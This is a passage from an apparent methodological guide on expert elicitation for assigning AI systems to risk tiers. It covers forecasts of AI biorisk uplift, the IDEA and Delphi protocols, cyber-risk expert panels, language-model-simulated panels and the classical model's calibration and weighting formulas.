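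The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the table does not establish that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject, even though the virologists knew the most about laboratory work and did worst. The gap closest to significance was between the virologists and everyone else on the group with models. Its *p*-value was 0.065, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6.5% of the time. For superforecasters against the two expert groups combined, the *p*-values were 0.239 with models and 0.727 without. Parry and colleagues also resampled their data many times and found the same order of the three groups in more than 75% of the samples. They call the order robust, which seems too strong if almost a quarter of the samples could have given a different one.

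All 77 forecasters were predicting the same trial, a bigger problem that more forecasters would not have solved. A superforecaster who tends to give low numbers looks accurate whenever the true value is low. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing definite conclusions from one noisy result.

The ranking also depends on whether the judges are assessed on how many beginners they expected to succeed or on how much difference they expected a model to make. The virologists expected 30% of beginners to succeed without models and 40% with them, a ratio of about 1.3. The superforecasters expected 8% and 16%, a ratio of 2. These ratios compare group medians, so they may not match what a typical member thought. Hong and colleagues' best estimate for the core tasks, from the same later analysis, is also about 1.3, but with enough uncertainty to include a doubling. So the virologists badly overestimated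 how many beginners would succeed, but they may have been right about how much difference a model makes, which matters more if the tier depends on marginal risk.

A person's group is also a poor guide to how accurate that person will be. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial and identified the most accurate fifth, which was 15 people. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. The other 20 superforecasters were outside the top fifth.

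The gaps are large enough to worry an organiser, whatever caused them. Suppose a developer had decided that a model belongs in a higher tier if at least 25% of beginners would succeed with its help. The choice of panel would then have determined the tier, because superforecasters would have put the model in the lower tier and virologists would have put it in the higher one. The mixed panel, at 27%, would have narrowly put it in the higher tier.

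### What the result did to estimates of risk

The same forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. On a scale whose bands each cover a factor of ten, the estimates of two fairly typical forecasters could be more than two bands apart.

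Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results of the trial. 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 most accurate forecasters it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These are small changes for a panel that had overestimated success with models about fivefold. They may be reasonable, because an outbreak depends on many things the trial didn't measure, such as how many people want to cause one. Or the panel may have been reluctant to abandon numbers they had already given.

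The estimates also became much closer together. Parry and colleagues think this came from learning the results and seeing one another's forecasts. Agreement is reassuring if it comes from the results, but less so if it comes from seeing other people's forecasts. The second survey supplied both, so it can't separate their effects.

METR (2026), an AI evaluation group that took part in the trial, still considers the exercise very informative, partly because experts had disagreed about what beginners could do without AI. It also values the forecasts as a reference point. Without them, many people could have seen the 5.2% figure and decided they had expected it all along.

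The forecasters may also have been wrong because the models made mistakes that newer ones no longer make. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a November reanalysis by researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a research institute, examined a task with a planning stage that participants could complete entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 participants with models who reached that stage got it right. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. This can't explain why the forecasts for the internet-only group were also too high, but it does mean that poor manual skill was a smaller part of the problem than the headline result suggested.

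The panel's newer forecasts could therefore be wrong in the other direction. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of people with models to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Both forecasts are close to the 2025 result, although the models have improved since. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study, which would show whether the panel has overcorrected.

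### The opposite mistake about AI progress

Experts have tended to guess too late when predicting how soon AI will pass a test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports when 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters expected AI to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard troubleshooting questions. The experts were highly qualified by the usual standards, as most had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Most participants expected the milestone after 2030, but testing with SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

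That mistake matters because the same experts had estimated how much the milestone would raise the risk. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Anyone who took both answers literally would have had to multiply their risk estimate by five in 2025 instead of some time in the 2030s.

Nobody seems to have done that. Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters after o3 had passed the milestone, and the median for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of disaster. The panel was different, so individual forecasters weren't necessarily inconsistent. They may also have doubted that a written test is strong evidence about real attacks, and the laboratory trial gave that doubt some support. Still, an organiser who collects conditional forecasts should go back to the same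 people when the condition is met and ask whether they stand by their answers.

Safeguards also had a large influence on the estimates. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports that experts lowered their risk estimate back to 0.4% on the assumption that developers adopted safeguards and companies selling synthetic genetic material had to screen orders, so the lower figure depends on how well those measures work.

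A longer record comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 for 169 superforecasters and domain experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-term questions had known answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found no overall difference in accuracy between the two groups. On AI, however, the domain experts were less wrong. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities each group gave to three results that AI systems later achieved on standard tests. The experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and the superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

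The superforecasters did better on the laboratory trial and worse on the AI tests. A general scepticism about dramatic change would explain both results, since it suited a question about beginners in a laboratory but not one about test scores. It is hard to tell in advance which questions such scepticism will suit.

The gap between test scores and practical work also appears when researchers measure people directly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had beginners solve difficult biology problems on a computer. The study used several of the same models as the laboratory trial. Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts without models on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty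 in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which casts some doubt on the 0.4% estimate.

This evidence has limits too. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, while 47 others typically did one programming task each. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. But these limits can't easily explain a fourfold difference. Models working alone often did better than beginners using them, so the beginners weren't getting everything the models could offer. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives average scores on the Virology Capabilities Test of 22% for leading experts, 28% for beginners with models, and 55% to 61% for the latest models alone.

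Within the same year, models gave beginners a large advantage in tasks done on a computer and no clear advantage in completing the core tasks of a laboratory. Someone who knew only the test scores would have overestimated the practical effect. Experience limited to laboratories might have led a person to underestimate how quickly the scores would rise. METR adds that a trial can understate a model's effect outside the trial, since participants may be slow to learn how to get the most from the model, and other developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to them.

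### Putting a panel together

The benefits office has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its panel should include caseworkers as well as engineers and supervisors, who can each estimate their own part of the process. Caseworkers know best how carefully anyone reads the fortieth draft of the day. But people close to the work can still misjudge it, as software developers have when estimating how much AI tools changed their own speed.

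The panel also needs claimants, or housing advisers who speak to them every day. An adviser may know that people who get a refusal letter often borrow money instead of appealing, so a count of appeals would miss most of the harm. Even good forecasters inside the office are unlikely to think of that.

The office should also add a few people with a record of accurate forecasts, even if they know nothing about housing. The evidence doesn't support replacing the specialists with them. The two groups did equally well over 38 questions, and each has beaten the other on particular questions. Since nobody knows in advance which group to believe, it is reasonable to use the median of a mixed panel, which will seldom be either the best or the worst available answer.

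The organiser should keep each group's separate answers as well as the combined result. In the laboratory forecasts, the overall medians of 12% and 27% did not show that virologists thought many beginners would manage without any AI. If the benefits office's engineers expect 200 wrong refusals a year and its caseworkers expect 900, the reason they differ is probably more useful than a combined estimate.

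The choice of people can decide the tier, so the office should choose the members before it learns what anyone thinks, and record why it chose each one. If existing members are asked to suggest others, then judging by Burgman's workshops, they will probably name whoever has been in the field longest, even though asking them is convenient.

Conflicts of interest are harder to manage, because the people who know most often have the most to gain. The supplier's engineers understand version 2.1 better than anyone, and their employer profits if it stays in the low tier. A caseworker who expects the system to replace colleagues has a reason to favour a higher tier. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave a panel that knew very little, so it is better to have all members declare their employers, shareholdings, consulting work and any public position on the question. The supplier can then present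 its evidence and answer questions without having its estimate counted. For milder conflicts, the organiser can calculate the result with and without the person concerned and report any change in tier.

The laboratory trial is a good example of disclosure. Hong and colleagues report that two of its funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, each had a representative on the advisory board. They add that funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. Sceptical readers may still worry about the arrangement.

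Finally, the office should test everyone on the panel, including the most senior member, with seed questions, which are questions from the field that the office can already answer or soon will. Burgman and colleagues suggest taking them from earlier cases, unpublished data and other places that have faced the same problem. The office could use last year's audited claims, or ask another council for the unpublished results of its pilot. The questions should resemble the judgement the panel has to make, because someone who can recite the error rates of five language models may still be poor at predicting how a tired caseworker will behave.

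Only one of the 124 people who attended Burgman's workshops refused to let the organisers use their answers, which suggests that most experts will accept being tested. The participants were in Australia and New Zealand, however, and Burgman and colleagues caution that people elsewhere may react differently. A short test can't reliably show which of two good judges is better. It is more useful for finding a respected expert whose answers are wrong by a factor of ten, or a junior colleague whom nobody would have nominated but whose answers are nearly always close.

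## Running the elicitation

The benefits office now has a panel of caseworkers, engineers, housing advisers and forecasters, and a question whose answer an audit can check. If it asked the panel in a meeting how many wrong refusals to expect, the most senior person would probably speak first and the other answers would cluster around that number, leaving the office with something closer to one opinion than a dozen. Elicitation procedures try to prevent this, mainly by having people write down their answers before they hear anyone else's.

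The best-known elicitation method is Delphi, which dates from work at RAND in the 1950s. As Lorenz and Fritz explain in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), each expert reads the same briefing and privately gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers, including the reasons for unusual ones, and the experts revise their estimates. The rounds continue until the answers settle. The 2015 review *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* lists reduced social pressure as a major strength compared with other group techniques.

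The drawback of waiting for answers to settle is that people may move towards the middle because they have learned something or because they are tired of being the odd one out, and the final numbers look the same either way. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure that does not aim for consensus. Experts give private estimates, discuss them and give private estimates again, and the organiser combines the final answers arithmetically. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) describes the discussion as a way to clear up ambiguous words, share evidence and test people's reasoning. The protocol grew out of Australian government requests for better advice on biosecurity.

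### From briefing pack to final answers

Most of the work comes before anyone gives an estimate. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks to put 20 to 30 questions to one group. They want a coordinator, a facilitator, an analyst and someone who owns the problem, though one person can fill several roles if there is no conflict of interest.

The office's briefing pack should contain the exact question (including its dates and assumed safeguards), instructions for answering, and a few practice questions with known answers. It should leave out last year's error rate, because people tend to stay close to the first number they see, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this tendency anchoring. Hemming and colleagues therefore recommend holding back background data until after the first round, so that experts start from their own reasoning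 and sources.

In their risk modelling method, Murray and colleagues give experts base rates, incident reports and similar past cases with the question. They have a good reason, since an expert can't estimate how much AI changes a figure without knowing the figure. But if the answers stay close to the baseline, nobody can tell whether the experts believe AI matters little or have just anchored on it. An organiser with enough experts could withhold the baseline from half of them and compare the answers.

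In the first step, investigation, the experts read the pack alone and ask what the words mean. A caseworker might ask whether a refusal counts if a supervisor reverses it the next morning. The facilitator should send the answer to all the experts, because others will have assumed an answer without asking. Each expert then sends in a private estimate.

The analyst returns all the estimates without names, and the group discusses them. If the estimates range from 200 to 900 wrong refusals, the facilitator can ask what would have to be true for 900 to be right. The group then hears the case for the extreme estimate without its author having to defend it in front of a manager. Anonymity is limited among a dozen colleagues, since people recognise each other's opinions. The second private estimate matters more than anonymity, because a junior caseworker can appear to agree in the meeting and still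 write down 900 afterwards.

The experts can hold the discussion by email, which is cheap and lets people join from anywhere, but it takes up a lot of their time and some threads never reach a conclusion. Workshops cost more, but participants usually accept the results more readily.

The best evidence that this works comes from a test using the Great Barrier Reef. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, randomly assigned 76 people with varying expertise to eight groups, which remotely estimated 14 future measurements of the reef. The groups' pooled answers were almost always more accurate than individuals' answers, and the second round improved both. This is good evidence for pooling answers and letting people revise them, but the study didn't compare the method with an ordinary meeting. Regularly monitored reef conditions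 are also easier to judge than a rare failure of new software.

### Four numbers instead of one

A single number doesn't show whether the expert would be surprised to be wrong by a factor of three. Asking for a range helps, but people tend to make their ranges too narrow, which is the usual form of overconfidence. When the answer is a quantity, the IDEA protocol therefore divides the question into four parts. Suppose the office wants to know how many of every 100 wrongly refused claimants will appeal. Each expert answers in this order:

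1. What is the lowest plausible number?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest numbers?

Experts give their limits before their best guess so that they think about evidence for extreme values before they have a number to anchor on. The word "plausible" discourages useless limits such as 0 and 100. Confidence starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the truth is more likely outside the range than inside it, which Hemming and colleagues say is rarely what the expert believes. If an expert gives 70% confidence on ten similar questions, about seven of the ranges should contain the truth.

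Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level before comparing them. Suppose a housing adviser's best guess is 10%, with a range of 4% to 25% and 60% confidence. A simple way to convert this range to 80% confidence is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, or four thirds. The lower distance grows from 6 points to 8 and the upper from 15 to 20, so the new range is 2% to 30%. If a caseworker gave the same three numbers with 90% confidence, the range would shrink to about 5% to 23%. Without the conversion, the two ranges would look identical even though the caseworker is much more confident.

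Stretching in proportion is only a convention. If the adviser's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side, going from 60% to 80% would take a factor of about 1.5 and give a range of roughly 1% to 33%. Proportional stretching can also produce impossible values. If the lowest number were 1% instead of 4%, the stretched range would start at −2%, and the analyst would have to cut it off at zero. Keeping the raw answers next to the converted ones is therefore worthwhile.

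For a yes-or-no event, such as whether a court will rule against the office, Hemming and colleagues ask only for a lowest, highest and best probability. They leave out the fourth part because experts would have to rate their confidence in probabilities that already express their confidence.

### Two panels on cyberattacks

SaferAI has used the IDEA protocol twice to estimate how much language models help cybercriminals. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the first attempt, a two-hour online workshop. It covered one step in an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group tries to develop and install malicious software. The experts were told that professional forecasters had put the chance of success at this step at 25% without AI. They then saw five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark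 of security puzzles. For each task, they estimated the chance of success if that were the hardest task the group's language model could solve.

The experts spent 15 minutes on each task: seven and a half to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The organisers split them into two small groups and separated people from the same organisation. They had invited 20 people. Eleven accepted, but two of those couldn't attend, and two more left after the first hour. The organisers then removed the answers of two who had misread the question, so the three hardest tasks had answers from only five people.

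The table shows each group's average final estimate. Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| About 2 hours | 39% | 30% |
| About 4 hours | 58% | 33% |
| 5½ hours | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. The second range is wide because the groups had adopted different arguments. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles and that using a model well is itself a rare skill.

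Both arguments are reasonable, but the groups discussed them separately. The groups had nearly agreed on the first task and were far apart by the second. With so few people, the sceptics may have ended up together by chance, or each group may have settled on an argument early and kept it. For the hardest task, the average of all five answers is 58%, although nobody gave a number between 38% and 70%. Reading each group's reasons to the other before the final estimates would have taken ten minutes and might have shown whether the disagreement was real.

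Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with every task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Some increase was justified, since a model that can solve hard tasks can usually solve easier ones too. Shuffling the tasks would have helped show how much of the increase was habit.

The second study gave people far more time. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack. A human panel worked on one, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, in which software locks up the victim's data until the victim pays. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The model of the attack had ten factors, from the number of criminal groups to the cost of recovery, and the experts estimated each factor for five levels of AI ability. Each expert therefore made 50 estimates,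 giving all four numbers and written reasons for each, and then took part in a second round. To save effort, the organisers left out any step that was already at least 85% likely to succeed without AI.

The experts worked in their own time and met online between the rounds. Murray and colleagues had prepared them with advice on forecasting and simple calibration exercises, and superforecasters questioned the experts' reasoning in the discussion. This seems a sensible role for superforecasters, who are good with probabilities but know little about ransomware.

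The discussion showed why the experts' estimates differed. On whether AI would attract new criminal groups, for instance, some experts argued that the main obstacle is getting established criminals to accept a newcomer, which a better model wouldn't change. The panel disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities, partly because probabilities, unlike quantities, can't exceed 100%. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable.

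Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. They published the figures so that other experts can point to the specific numbers they think are wrong.

### What 272 experts can rank

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 experts, put much broader questions to many more people. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to weapons, in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Participants did this once assuming that companies and governments took no further precautions, and once assuming that they took cost-effective ones.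 In the second and third rounds, participants saw charts of everyone's answers with anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. 214 people completed all three rounds.

Dividing points among levels suits this purpose because a participant can express both a likely moderate harm and a small chance of disaster. The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe without further precautions was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false information. With precautions, the estimate was still above 10% for five risks.

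The study can rank kinds of risk only roughly. The top five have average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means little. The ranking also depends on the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, but twentieth on severity. Experts rated only the fields they claimed to know, so comparing two risks partly means comparing two panels, each of which may be unusually worried about its own subject.

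The percentages deserve less trust than the ranking because, according to the study, they "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The severity scale also has a gap between "severe", which ends at $10 billion, and "catastrophic", so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

None of this can place a particular system in a tier. The 12.8% for false information covers every AI system in the world and everyone who uses one. The benefits office needs to know about one version of one product, 40,000 decisions and a caseworker's check, and nobody asked the experts about those. The organisers also deliberately left "cost-effective" precautions vague, so participants may have imagined quite different ones. The drafting system doesn't belong in the high tier just because it sometimes makes false statements and false information is among the top five risks. The office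 could use the 24 risks as a list of harms to ask about, and a regulator could use the ranking to decide which tiers to define first.

### Panels simulated by language models

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and few people understand both AI and the harm in question. Murray and colleagues therefore simulated experts for the other eight kinds of attack by instructing a language model to answer as a particular kind of specialist.

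Lorenz and Fritz automate the whole procedure. They give five copies of a model different roles, such as network defender, former intelligence analyst or compliance officer. Each copy receives the same evidence and returns an estimate with reasons. Another copy acts as mediator and summarises the spread and the main arguments without attributing them. The five then revise their estimates. Rerunning the human ransomware study this way took about 11 minutes. It cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

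To test accuracy against known answers, the researchers hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores and descriptions. Across three benchmarks, the two models' estimates correlated with the true scores at between 0.91 and 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other systems' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers removed the names and descriptions, the correlation turned negative on two of the benchmarks, which shows that the panels had used that evidence. Memory doesn't explain the results, because the models made errors about three to four times as large when asked to recall scores from the oldest benchmark without any context.

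These results are impressive, but the task is easier than estimating risk because it mostly involves placing one system among others with known scores. On one benchmark, the largest miss came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen, and questions about the risk from future models usually concern such systems. The test used only one round, so it can't show whether the mediator helps. The panels were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

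Comparisons with human experts are harder to interpret because the humans disagree. When Lorenz and Fritz reran SaferAI's two-hour workshop with simulated experts, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates were on average 5 points from those of one human group, Group A, while the two human groups were 17 points apart. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were mostly higher than Group A's, by about 13 points. SaferAI's own simulated experts had resembled the more cautious humans. An organiser's choice of model may therefore determine which human experts the simulated estimates resemble.

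On ransomware, Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts' probabilities stayed within 6% of the human ones on average. But simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. Lorenz and Fritz had similar trouble with quantities. With a baseline of 10 criminal groups without AI, the median human estimate for the most capable AI was 30 groups, while the GPT-5.1 panel estimated 27 and the Claude panel 175. They also reran a well-known study of ice sheets and sea level, and both panels gave about half the human estimate for 2050 with high warming.

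A more basic worry is that five experts simulated by the same model may not be independent. In the first round on ransomware, different roles played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, these gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Anyone who saw only one model's final answers would think the panel was almost certain, even though other models disagreed with it almost as much as before.

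The experts on such a panel can make the same mistake, as happened on one question. On their worksheet, the experts read that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. They then had to estimate the average ransom. The human panel gave figures around $550,000, as the organisers intended. In both simulated panels, four of the five experts multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. This was a defensible reading of an unclear question, but it made the answer less than a third of what it should have been. In the Claude panel, only one expert's answer, $575,000, followed the intended reading and could have exposed the problem. That expert lowered it to $275,000 after the mediator reported that one estimate was notably higher than the rest.

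Mixing models would not have fully corrected the misreading, because it appeared in models from two companies. Restating the question more clearly did, and every simulated expert then started with an estimate within 6% of $550,000.

This suggests that simulated panels are better suited to testing questions than to replacing people. For a few dollars, the benefits office could try its questions on several models before sending them to a dozen people, and rewrite any that the models interpret differently. It could also rerun the questions cheaply to see what an estimate depends on. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer observations to the ice-sheet briefing, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. If the office does use simulated estimates, it should report each model separately and keep the first-round answers, which show more of the disagreement. It should also avoid relying on a model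 from the company whose system it is assessing.

### Faults visible in the record

Before combining the estimates, the analyst should read the answers for signs that an expert misunderstood, lost interest or ran out of time. On one factor in the ransomware study, an expert gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability. That could be what the expert believed, because some experts thought that whether a victim pays depends more on company policy than on the attacker's skill, or the expert could have just copied the number down the column. Another answer was a third of the figure without AI, which taken literally means AI would hinder the criminals. The written reasons may settle such cases, and if they don't, the facilitator can ask the expert.

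Experts' ranges need to be checked separately from their best guesses. Murray and colleagues tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another. A low correlation is a warning sign of overconfidence but not proof, because an expert who knows a fact that the others have missed should be both far from the average and sure of the answer. A simpler check is whether an expert's ranges widen as the questions move from present-day AI to systems nobody has seen. If they never do, the expert has probably stopped thinking about the ranges.

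Experts sometimes answer a different question from the one asked. In the two-hour workshop, one expert lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30% after the discussion, apparently because they had misread the question at first. Two others gave lower final estimates for the third task than for the second, although a model that can solve harder tasks should be at least as useful. One of them wrote that the previous model might be more helpful to the attackers, and so was probably judging the task itself instead of the model that could solve it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, participants' comments showed that they didn't know how to apply a scale of harm to people to the welfare of AI systems, and the organisers left that risk out of their main charts.

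Removing a mistaken answer, as the workshop's organisers did for two people, is reasonable but risky, because an organiser who dislikes an estimate can easily believe that the expert misread the question. It is safer to ask the expert to answer again and to report the result with and without the original answer.

Experts can also give sensible reasons for a poor estimate. Two experts can list the same obstacles and still differ sixfold on how much they matter. Lorenz and Fritz used a language model to sort 1,862 written explanations, from humans and simulated experts, by the kinds of argument they contained. After they controlled for the panel and the question, the arguments explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates.

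Fatigue shows up mostly as missing or unchanged answers. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. The ransomware experts had to make 50 estimates in each round, and Lorenz and Fritz found that they left 13% of the boxes for reasons empty. In later rounds, the 272-expert study filled in each participant's earlier answers. This saves effort, but an unchanged answer might mean that the person reconsidered it and kept it, or clicked past it. The benefits office could ask people to confirm each answer they keep, and give the two halves of the panel the questions in opposite orders. If a question gets narrower ranges and shorter reasons when it comes last, the panel is probably tired and the office should ask fewer questions.

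## Scoring answers, combining them and assigning a tier

The benefits office now has to combine its panel's differing answers into one estimate and use that estimate to assign a tier. It could count everyone equally or use performance weighting, which gives more weight to people who did better on seed questions. The best-known method of performance weighting is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have since used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food poisoning.

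### How the classical model scores calibration

Each expert answers every question with three numbers, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest number, an even chance that it is below the middle one, and a 5% chance that it is above the highest.

Answers from the IDEA protocol need converting to percentiles first. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues stretch each range to 90% confidence, then treat its ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles and the best guess as the 50th. The housing adviser's estimate of the share of claimants who would appeal becomes 1% at the 5th percentile, 10% at the 50th and 32.5% at the 95th.

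The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert's percentiles are right, the true values of the seed questions should fall into the bins with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. With 20 questions, that would ideally mean one truth below the 5th percentile, nine in each of the middle bins and one above the 95th. As Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, the analyst measures the gap between these expected shares, *p*, and the observed shares, *s*, with a quantity called relative information:

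*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

The sum runs over the four bins, and an empty bin adds nothing. The result is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The analyst multiplies it by twice the number of seed questions. For an expert whose percentiles are right, the product roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, so a higher score is better.

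Suppose the adviser answers ten seed questions, and the numbers of true values in the four intervals are 0, 5, 5 and 0. The relative information is ln(0.5/0.45), or 0.105. Multiplying by 20 gives 2.1, and the calibration score is 0.55. For an engineer whose counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, six of the ten true values are outside ranges that should have contained about nine. The relative information is 0.75, the product is 15, and the calibration score is about 0.002.

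| Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The top row is the best result possible with ten questions, because each bin must hold a whole number of true values. The fourth row shows someone like Ben, who always guesses low. All ten true values are inside this person's ranges, but nine are above the best guess. The classical model adjusts the weight given to such an expert's numbers but leaves the numbers unchanged. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration" because engineers, who calibrate instruments by adjusting them, tend to assume that the model adjusts experts' numbers too.

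Analysts usually call an expert statistically accurate if the score is at least 0.05. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into differences above that threshold, partly because the chi-squared curve is a poor approximation with only ten questions. The scoring also counts a true value that exactly equals the expert's 50th percentile as falling below it, so an expert whose best guess was exactly right nine times out of ten could fail the test.

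### Information and weights

A well-calibrated expert can still give useless answers, such as Ana's identical 50% forecasts or very wide ranges. The classical model therefore adds an information score, which is higher when an expert concentrates probability in a small part of the possible range.

For each question, the analyst takes the span from the lowest 5th percentile to the highest 95th percentile that any expert gave, widens it if necessary to include the true value of a seed question, and then extends it by 10% at each end. The analyst then spreads each expert's probability evenly within each bin. The information score uses the same formula as before, Σ *fᵢ* ln(*fᵢ* / *rᵢ*), where *f* is the probability in each bin (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) and *r* is the bin's share of the whole span. If the span is 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and halving the width to percentiles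 of 40, 50 and 60 raises the score to 1.15.

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the average information score:

*wₑ* = *CₑIₑ* / Σ *CI*

*Cₑ* and *Iₑ* are the expert's calibration and information scores, and the sum runs over the panel. Anyone whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off gets no weight. Suppose the adviser's information score is 0.6 and the engineer's is 1.2. The products of the two scores are 0.33 for the adviser and 0.002 for the engineer, so the adviser gets 99.3% of the weight and the engineer 0.7%, although the engineer's information score is twice as high. With a cut-off of 0.05, the engineer would get no weight.

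If two more of the true answers had fallen inside the engineer's ranges, for a count of 2, 3, 3, 2, the engineer's weight would have been 27%. Two questions can therefore have a large effect on an expert's weight. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 seed questions for a study with up to 35 real ones. Earlier advice was eight to ten.

The analyst usually tries several cut-offs and keeps the one whose combined answer scores best on the seed questions. This often gives one or two experts all the weight. The others still matter a little because their answers help set the span. In one study of ice sheets, removing an expert who had no weight lowered the combined calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

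### Seed questions for an AI deployment

The benefits office might ask its panel:

- In another council's unpublished pilot, what percentage of 500 deliberate errors did caseworkers catch?
- In the supplier's unpublished evaluation of version 2.0, what percentage of 1,000 old claims did the model wrongly refuse?
- How many complaints about computer-drafted letters did five other councils record last year?
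- What percentage of the housing appeals decided next month will succeed?

Hanea and Nane consider the last kind the best because it is a prediction about the subject itself and nobody can look up the answer. They would use past results from a neighbouring subject only as a last resort. They also want seed questions to have the same format as the real ones and to be hard enough to require a judgement about uncertainty instead of a good memory.

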